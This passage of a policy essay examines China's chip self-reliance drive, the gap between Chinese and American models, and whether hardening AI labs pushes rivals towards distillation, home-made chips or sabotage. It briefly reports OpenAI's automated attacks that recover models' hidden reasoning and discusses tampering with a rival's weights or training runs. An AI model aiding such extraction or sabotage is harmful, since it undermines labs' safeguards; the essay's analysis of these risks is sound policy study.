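Until recently China had to import these machines too. In July 2026 Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, began making its own, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools*. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives a figure of 130 for ASML. An anonymous source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

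*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a group that had forecast a month earlier that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing do not refute a forecast about commercial scale. If 20 are working reliably in Chinese factories by the end of 2027, the forecast will look much too pessimistic.

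### The prototype in Shenzhen

China is also trying to copy the EUV machine. Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype that engineers completed in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype produces extreme ultraviolet light, but in August 2026 James still described it as having made no chips. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

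Former ASML engineers built the machine, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and found former colleagues in the laboratory also using aliases. Two people who knew the project said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV secrets, but it cannot control where they work afterwards. In 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support.

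As ASML's experience shows, an AI lab could restrict access to its secrets for years and still lose them when its specialists retire. Even with the engineers' knowledge, the team has struggled to obtain mirrors as precise as those from the German company Zeiss, which take months to make. It salvages parts from old ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks.

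Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls the result a "nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged components". Reuters' sources call it operational because it generates light, but that is only the first step, and both accounts agree that the machine has made no chips. A different Chinese project shows more clearly how much work remains. According to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, the start-up Langdao Silex announced a light source of just over 15 watts in October 2026, while commercial machines need roughly 500.

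Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, doubts that China can build an EUV machine for mass production within ten years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters it was "just a question of timeline", because China can study machines that already work. Neither expects Chinese EUV machines to relieve the shortage of AI chips soon.

### Factories and memory

SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, makes the processors for Huawei's AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers (discs of silicon) a month by the end of 2025 and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei, it could produce tens of millions of AI processors a year. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, says SMIC is stuck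 at the 7-nanometre generation and may be struggling to make good AI chips in large numbers. Both could be right, because a factory can process many wafers and still get too few fast chips from them.

The shortage of memory is more serious. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, and American controls have cut Chinese companies off from the latest versions made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even including chips that use stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, the share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

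The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result by another method. It assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considered very generous. Even so, it estimated that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output doubles, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

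### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models

Huawei's newest Ascend AI accelerators, the 950 series, are the first to use memory that Huawei designed itself. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the next model, the 960DT, will go on sale in early rather than late 2027, with the 970 to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei says each generation will have roughly twice the computing power of the previous one, which would make the 980 about eight times as powerful as the 950. But Nvidia is also improving its chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to remain three to four years behind through 2030.

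Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 in one cluster. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), the company has already deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", which are groups of tightly linked chips. Linking chips is a sensible way to use weaker technology, but it does not solve the memory shortage, because every extra chip needs its own memory. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed scarce components. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

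Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerators delivered in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. That is 41 per cent by number of chips, regardless of how powerful each one is. Bernstein Research, cited by Forkast, forecasts that Chinese chipmakers will be able to meet all domestic demand by 2028. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures for memory or with a 60 per cent price rise, unless Chinese companies end up wanting far less computing power than American ones.

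Software is another obstacle. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and must adapt and retest their code to use Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* says CANN has more than four million developers but is still much smaller than CUDA. DeepSeek's V4 model suggests the switch may be manageable, since Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports that both Huawei and Nvidia chips supported it from the day of its release.

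However, running a finished model is easier than training one, and most of the work that Chinese labs have moved to Chinese chips is running models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. In September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs were still training mostly on Nvidia chips.

Some of those were probably chips that Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. According to Just Security, an American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, a more advanced generation of Nvidia chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that in November a study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting they were trained on Blackwells. The patterns cannot prove smuggling,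 because a Chinese company could have rented Blackwells in a data centre abroad. Either way, China is not yet training its best models independently.

### How far Chinese models trail

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips, but each available measurement has limits. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best models overall. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the category also includes American models and leaves out any Chinese models whose weights aren't public, so the figure is only a rough guide to China's position.

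The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared Chinese and American models more directly in July 2026. It found two Chinese models four to seven months behind. This finding covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the lag could be larger or smaller in biology or mathematics. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months since 2023, but a three-year average doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

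All three figures probably understate the gap somewhat, because American labs keep some of their strongest models from the public. If the distillation allegations are right, the figures also partly reflect copying, so they do not measure what Chinese developers could do alone.

A gap of a few months is still surprisingly small for a country with so much less computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a similar share, with China having access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip), within a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. The estimate includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

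Part of the explanation is that a follower needs less computing power than the leader. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a developer seven months behind needs only about 55 per cent of what the leader used, provided it has learned the new techniques by then. A developer can also concentrate its chips on one model, so a country with a fifth of the American total can still carry out a few very large training runs.

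### What self-reliance costs

China's EUV project is secret, so any estimate of its total cost would be a guess, but the parts with known prices are expensive. ASML needed nearly two decades and billions of euros to go from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China can learn from ASML's machines, but it also has to replace suppliers that ASML could simply pay, such as Zeiss. Aishengna, the company making the older type of machine, began in 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. That is roughly 2,000 times the estimated price of the 16 million answers in Anthropic's first distillation accusation, and it covers only part of one stage of the supply chain.

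Hiring engineers is the cheap part of building chips at home. China's recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Even at the higher amount, bonuses for 100 people would total $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine.

Domestic substitution also deprives Chinese developers of better chips. Reuters reported in November 2026 that around 600,000 Nvidia H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, those chips would increase China's total computing power by about 21 per cent (600,000 ÷ 2.8 million). Beijing is giving that up, at least for now, to protect the market for Chinese chips.

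Chip sales recover some of the money spent on domestic substitution. Huawei expected to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That is a large business, though Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter. Each sale also gives Huawei money and experience for developing its next generation of chips, and the factories that make its AI chips can make chips for phones, cars and weapons too.

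Blocking the chips has cost the United States much less. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending in October made up only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The investment bank Jefferies thought new American rules on overseas data centres could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in the following year, but Nvidia expected no loss because other customers were waiting for every advanced chip it could make (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). As long as that demand lasts, export controls impose a large expense on China at little cost to the United States. The Soviet scientists had promised the opposite, that getting past a barrier would cost far less than building it.

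This could change if demand for AI chips falls, or if Huawei uses its protected home market to become a serious competitor abroad. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. But Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had no plans for large-scale exports because it could not meet demand at home. Some countries with urgent needs might get limited quantities, he said, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

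### A matching programme with customers

Domestic substitution resembles the Soviet programme of 1985 more than the countermeasures of 1987. Like the planners of D-20 and SK-1000, China is trying to build its own version of what its rival has. It is trying to reproduce nearly all of the American supply chain, and there is no shortcut for most of it. Soviet engineers could counter lasers by spinning their missiles, without building a laser of their own, but training a large model requires a great deal of computing power.

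Both programmes also contain work that does not fit the label. SK-1000 included space mines, which were countermeasures. Huawei's clusters of weaker chips and SMIC's repeated exposures are cheaper ways round a missing technology, although the overall programme is meant to match the original. Both programmes also reward impressive prototypes. Skif-DM is the Soviet example, and Korean experts told The Korea Herald that Chinese announcements about EUV may reflect pressure to show results for state money and attract more of it.

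The comparison is weaker on who wanted the programme, because the pressure in Moscow came from the ministries that built weapons, while in Beijing it comes from the leadership. Many of the companies that would have to use the Chinese chips would rather buy from Nvidia. Chinese regulators have discussed making them buy Chinese chips in return for permission to import American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Most of the Soviet projects faded away when money got tight, but the Chinese programme is less likely to because it has so much support from the top.

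China also has better reasons to match its rival than Moscow had. Moscow needed only to get its missiles past an American shield that might never have worked, and a shield of its own would have been useful only in a nuclear war. Nvidia's chips already work, and China wants chips like them for everyday use. An Ascend chip is useful as soon as someone installs it. The high cost of substitution is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has made the same mistake as Moscow in 1985.

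China has combined matching with cheaper methods. Just Security lists stockpiling, smuggling, front companies and renting computers abroad among the ways Chinese firms have dealt with each new restriction. Some have physically carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. These methods resemble the Soviet countermeasures much more than matching does, and they give Chinese developers time while Huawei and SMIC try to catch up.

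### Export controls came first

The programme has mostly tracked American restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines. In 2018 Washington began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In 2019 it barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence, and China began offering large bonuses to chip experts working abroad. Washington imposed much broader controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022. RAND did not publish its security levels for model weights until 2024, and the strictest security measures at Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2026.

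Washington loosened the controls for a time. It let Nvidia sell a weakened chip, the H20, in mid-2025, and in December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) gives the conditions of the formal rule published on 15 January 2026. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, and importing them for testing incurred a 25 per cent tariff. Tom's Hardware reports that some officials hoped the sales would slow China's drive for chip independence.

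Beijing was already discouraging the use of foreign chips. In November 2025, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, Reuters reported a directive that new state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips. In January China agreed to import several hundred thousand Nvidia H200s, then became more reluctant. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from their government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Beijing was also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because every chip had to pass through the United States. Several large internet companies eventually obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

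On 16 November Washington tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The next day Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s or similar licensed chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at home, and Beijing had been rejecting the chips. Either could explain the decision.

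Beijing's refusals show that substitution is now more than a way to cope with a shortage, since China would otherwise presumably have taken every H200 it could get. Its leaders also seem to want protection against the next American restriction, and Washington did tighten its rules again less than a year after Trump approved the H200.

These steps had nothing to do with how well OpenAI or Anthropic guarded their weights. A thief who had the weights of the best American model would still need computers to run it, so home-made chips are not a substitute for stealing a model. Better chips would make such a theft more valuable to China, since it could run the stolen model for more users. Training Chinese models is the only part of the programme that could replace theft, and Chinese companies would have been doing that anyway to have something to sell.

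## Whether hardening would push rivals to other routes

China's chip programme started before American labs had done much to protect themselves, and by most estimates a determined state could still have broken into those labs in 2026. So nobody has yet seen how a rival responds to a lab it cannot steal from. Some analysts think such a rival would fall behind. Others expect it to find another route, or to damage the American projects so that nobody gets too far ahead.

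### The case for closing off theft

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for much tighter lab security in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought leaked research techniques were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He estimated that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, and that American export controls had raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. One year of leaked techniques could therefore cancel out the controls. He thought that over several years, the secrets could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

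Stolen weights worried him less at the time, because China could not learn how to build GPT-4's successor from a copy of GPT-4. He expected that to change once a model could do AI research by itself. A thief could then use the stolen model to develop the next one, and the United States would lose its lead.

Labs complain that strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner replied that a country is better off keeping 90 per cent of its speed as an advantage than losing the whole advantage to theft. This assumes that China has no other source of progress. Suppose American labs make 10 units of progress a year without strict security and 9 with it. If China can progress only through theft, strict security raises the yearly growth of the American lead from 0 units to 9. If China can make 7 units a year through its own research, distillation and hiring, the lead grows by only 2. If it can make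 9, the lead does not grow.

Aschenbrenner himself recognised one of those other sources when he warned that a Chinese lab could offer any well-informed researcher $100 million. He thought only dozens of people needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, so a lab could vet and monitor them. He also wanted them to have less freedom to leave.

He also predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years, and that the labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Two years later, Chinese models were only months behind. This small gap does not prove him right, because distillation and good Chinese research would also explain it.

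Later writers have described more ways to steal. War on the Rocks (2025) described an attack that reveals a small model's architecture through the electricity its hardware uses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) said it was likely that more than one foreign power had already penetrated the labs, and warned that Chinese components could carry hidden access into American data centres. Replacing those suppliers would take years. If these writers are right, closing off theft means closing dozens of separate openings, which is more expensive than it sounds. The post *implications of the ai security gap* argues more modestly that a lab gains from better security even if the best state hackers can still get in, though it accepts that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot.

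### Going round the defences

*Displacement* occurs when a rival blocked on one route shifts its effort to another. Karl Mueller, a specialist in deterrence, describes the problem in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. Mueller writes that a defence with gaps may have little value because "an adversary can choose to attack the weak points that remain". He is writing about missile strikes, hacking and sabotage, but the same reasoning applies equally to a lab that protects its model's weights while selling access to the model's answers.

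Mueller does not expect a rival to give up on theft, however. He thinks China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then using the technology more effectively. That strategy would make espionage a priority. Hardening would hurt such a follower, but how much would depend on what it could still learn by other means.

Few writers compare AI with SDI, and those who do mostly focus on topics other than lab security. In *Star Wars Syndrome*, Sen and Pradhan (2025) compare SDI with Stargate, a plan announced at $500 billion to build AI data centres in the United States. They consider both reactive projects that harm American interests. *The New Star War?* compares SDI with the AI arms race in general.

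James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Mueller, comes closer to the Soviet scientists' reasoning. He argues that even if AI gave a country the perfect missile shield that Reagan wanted, a nuclear power could smuggle small bombs into that country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. This is an asymmetric response to a shield, but it concerns nuclear weapons, not AI labs. Its main lesson for the labs is that a very good defence against one method of attack can leave other methods available.

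### Sabotage as a response

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a government to sabotage a rival's project if it sees the rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They expect neither side to rush for dominance if each knows the other can do this. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

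States can act against a rival's AI project with increasing severity, starting with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model's weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade its training. Open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres are more severe. "Superintelligence Strategy" considers it implausible that labs can keep out a superpower. It also argues against hardening data centres, by analogy with the ABM Treaty, which kept both sides vulnerable.

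On this view, hardening could push a rival towards more violent methods instead of towards distillation. A government that cannot spy on a lab does not know how close the lab is to a dangerous breakthrough, and one that cannot quietly tamper with a training run has only more conspicuous options left. Distillation and home-made chips would not warn it of a breakthrough either. The research group IAPS argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China has a strategic interest in following American AI development closely. That would give China a reason to keep spying on the labs even if it could get good models elsewhere.

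Sabotage is the closest parallel to the Soviet space mines and anti-satellite weapons, which were meant to attack the American system without giving Moscow one of its own. Although sabotage doesn't give the attacker new technology, it can narrow the gap between two countries as much as theft can. If China is six months behind, stealing techniques that save it three months would halve the gap, and so would sabotage that delays the leading American lab by three months. Someone who had evidently worked on the original MAIM paper made this connection in a reply to one critique, calling the theft of weights arguably a type of "maiming".

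That critique, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and its victim usually knows who launched it. AI progress is gradual, so it is hard to say when China should strike. A lab can hide some of its work, and a company can rebuild a data centre. China would also have to consider retaliation, since the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The reply proposed a clearer line, which a lab would cross by setting thousands of AI systems to do research without people. This research would probably take months to produce results, and the reply argued that outsiders could detect it in time to intervene.

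Other critics focus on that last claim. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, is one such objection, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such plans assume outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that capable nations would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence.

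The critics give good reasons to doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace, but less reason to think a frightened government would never try sabotage. A state can tamper with a rival's training run even if deterrence is unreliable. Mueller's fast follower, a country that depends on copying American models, has a better reason for restraint, because it would lose its source if it stopped the Americans from building them.

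### A choice between three routes

Better security against theft can raise a rival's costs only to the cost of its next cheapest route. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival can get an advanced model by theft for 10, by distillation for 40, or by building its own chips and models for 300, and that all three routes deliver the same thing. The rival steals the model. If better security raises the cost of theft to 1,000, the rival switches to distillation and pays 40, only 30 more than before, so raising the cost of theft above 40 was wasted effort.

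If the lab closes off distillation too, the rival has to pay 300, which is 290 more than at the start. Closing off only distillation would have achieved nothing, because the rival would have kept stealing. A lab that assessed the two measures separately would value them at 30 and 0 and could easily reject both, even though they are worth 290 together.

In reality, the routes give the rival different things. Theft gives it the whole model, while distillation gives it an imitation of some of the model's abilities. Home-made chips and models take years to build, but no foreign company or government can cut off the supply. The next table shows an invented value to the rival for each result, in the same units as the costs.

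| Route | Value to the rival | Cost before hardening | Net gain before | Cost after hardening | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 500 | 10 | 490 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Distillation | 150 | 40 | 110 | 40 | 110 |
| Substitution | 400 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

The rival still moves from theft to distillation, but its net gain falls from 490 to 110. Of that 380 drop, 30 is extra spending and 350 is the difference in value between a stolen model and a distilled one. Closing off distillation too would now reduce the gain by only another 10, because substitution is nearly as attractive. With these values, Aschenbrenner is right to put theft first, even though displacement happens as his opponents would expect.

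The result reverses if distillation works well. If a distilled model is worth 450, the rival gains 410 from it. Closing off theft then lowers the rival's gain by only 80, and closing off distillation as well lowers it by a further 310. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of a model's ability distillation can transfer. OpenAI has begun to study this for hacking skills, according to *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI's researchers trained the same student model with and without the teacher's exact reasoning to see how much the reasoning added.

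The rival's choice of route also depends on how it plans to use the model. A distilled model may be good enough for a factory that needs software to inspect its products, but useless to a military that needs the best available model. If so, the military would have to turn directly to substitution once hardening blocked theft.

A rival can also use several routes at once, as China does. A government that has stolen a model gains little by distilling the same model, so hardening should make distillation more valuable and lead the rival to put more effort into it. The rival's chip programme may not grow at all, because a stolen model is more useful to a country with many chips to run it on, and hardening removes that one reason to build them.

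### Which came first

Rivals took up the other routes before the labs hardened, so hardening did not cause them to do so. China was offering large bonuses to foreign chip experts in 2019. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files, and received his Chinese job offer, in 2022. The American agencies date the distillation campaigns to late 2024 at the latest. Anthropic and OpenAI did not adopt their strictest measures until 2026.

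By Aschenbrenner's account, security was poor in mid-2024, between Ding's theft and the first known campaigns. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. That rating is stronger evidence than his own description, because he wanted to alarm his readers.

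Distillation also has a better documented cause. The Reuters review in The Straits Times connects it with the shortage of chips. The practice continued as American models improved. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents. Neither project is evidence that anyone had tried and failed to steal an OpenAI model.

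The dates also pose a problem for the route-choice example, because Chinese companies were distilling models in 2024, when the example assumes theft was much cheaper. Some may also have stolen secrets without anyone noticing. But theft is harder and riskier for a company than for a state. An intelligence service has hackers and can protect them from prosecution. A developer that sells its models abroad risks criminal charges and the loss of foreign customers if it steals weights, while distillation is not illegal in itself. Hardening would not change the plans of a company that never meant to steal a model.

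Hardening would increase such a company's distillation only if the company had been getting useful secrets from the state, then lost them and looked for a replacement. This may have happened, but nobody has published evidence of it. The other routes began too early for hardening to have caused them. It may have helped them grow since, but better American models, tighter chip controls and improved detection would also produce higher counts of distillation.

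### What displacement would look like

A change in the mix of attempts after a security upgrade would be much better evidence, especially if other labs did not upgrade at the same time. Suppose labs A and B each record 40 attempted intrusions and 100 distillation campaigns in a year. Lab A then hardens its systems. The next year it records 10 attempted intrusions and 150 campaigns, while lab B records 40 and 140. Campaigns rose by 50 at lab A, but they rose by 40 at lab B without an upgrade, so the upgrade probably accounts for only about 10 of lab A's extra campaigns. Lab A had 30 fewer attempted intrusions, which suggests that about a third of the blocked effort moved to distillation.

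If intrusions at lab B had instead increased from 40 to 70, the thieves would probably have changed targets and kept their method. A country that secured only its best lab could then face more theft from its other labs.

Real counts would be harder to interpret. A lab with better monitoring notices attempts it used to miss, so recorded intrusions may increase while actual ones fall. The figures also leave out the best spies, who are never detected. Investigators would need to follow the same groups over time, or to learn about a rival's budgets and orders from inside its government. Kataev's papers provided the second kind of evidence for the Soviet programmes.

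The available evidence shows displacement on a small scale, within distillation, with developers keeping the method but finding a different source of answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that automatically switch to another access route when an American company blocks the one in use. Moonshot also reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. Tom's Hardware judged that companies might be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but would find it harder to stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

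Labs have recently tightened their defences against distillation. OpenAI used automated attackers to try to recover its models' hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These are OpenAI's own tests, and customers can still see the final answers. But if distillation has become much harder, some of those who relied on it may try to hire more American researchers or break into labs. If more intrusions are traced to the same companies over the next year, that would suggest that closing the public route had made theft more attractive.

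### Who might steer Beijing's choice

Velikhov and his colleagues could argue for a cheap response because they understood the American programme, knew its critics and had access to Soviet leaders. It still took them years to prevail over the arms industry. The Soviet history is a good guide only if Chinese AI experts play a similar part, and there is little sign in their public writing that they do.

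Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang, of a policy institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studied the American Stargate plan for a project commissioned by China's science ministry. Li and Yang (2025), in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (roughly, "The challenges and lessons of Stargate for China's AI development"), expect tighter technological restrictions and fiercer competition for skilled people. They recommend pursuing breakthroughs in core technology, funding more research and bringing leading experts back from abroad. This is a case for building at home and hiring openly. Soviet ministries made a similar case for matching SDI in 1985, though the Soviet Union had no comparable supply of experts abroad to bring home.

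Two other studies focus more on relations between the countries. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, describe American policy as driven by national security and increasingly systematic in its use of sanctions. They favour cooperation in selected areas, such as AI risk research and crisis prevention. Cai Cuihong, in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?"), calls the relationship "symbiotic competition" and recommends that China improve its own technology while deepening international cooperation.

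None of these abstracts mentions the security of American labs, and Chinese writing on that subject is hard to find. The lack of such writing is weak evidence about what Chinese officials think, because a scholar paid by a ministry is unlikely to publish advice on bypassing a foreign company's security. Any internal studies would be as secret as the Soviet papers were in 1987.

Beijing has supported distillation, one of the cheaper routes, without any visible campaign by scientists. In January 2026 eight government agencies published policies on AI in manufacturing that encouraged distillation as one way to develop models for industry. The documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models in particular. Chinese developers, who were apparently already using the method, have since asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised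 collection for training begins.

In Moscow, scientists recommended countermeasures while industry wanted to match the Americans. In China, companies have adopted distillation, the inexpensive method, for their own reasons, while experts' published advice mostly favours building more at home. Even the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned against overusing the method.

The choice also depends on what Beijing wants from AI. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, disputes the American story of a race to superintelligence that one country will win. The manufacturing policy partly supports him, since it promotes smaller, cheaper models for factories. A government seeking such models would lose less from a hardened lab than one that urgently wanted the world's best model.

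But Chinese officials also value their strongest models enough to restrict them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. Alibaba, which had often made its models' weights public, released its latest flagship model without them. China may soon have to protect its own models from theft, and its engineers would then learn firsthand which kinds of hardening work.

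Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly in November that models were getting close to being good enough at hacking to do real harm, and would soon know enough biology to do so too. He used to work at OpenAI, so he knows a leading American lab from the inside, much as Velikhov's circle knew American physicists. It is not publicly known whether China's leaders ask his advice.
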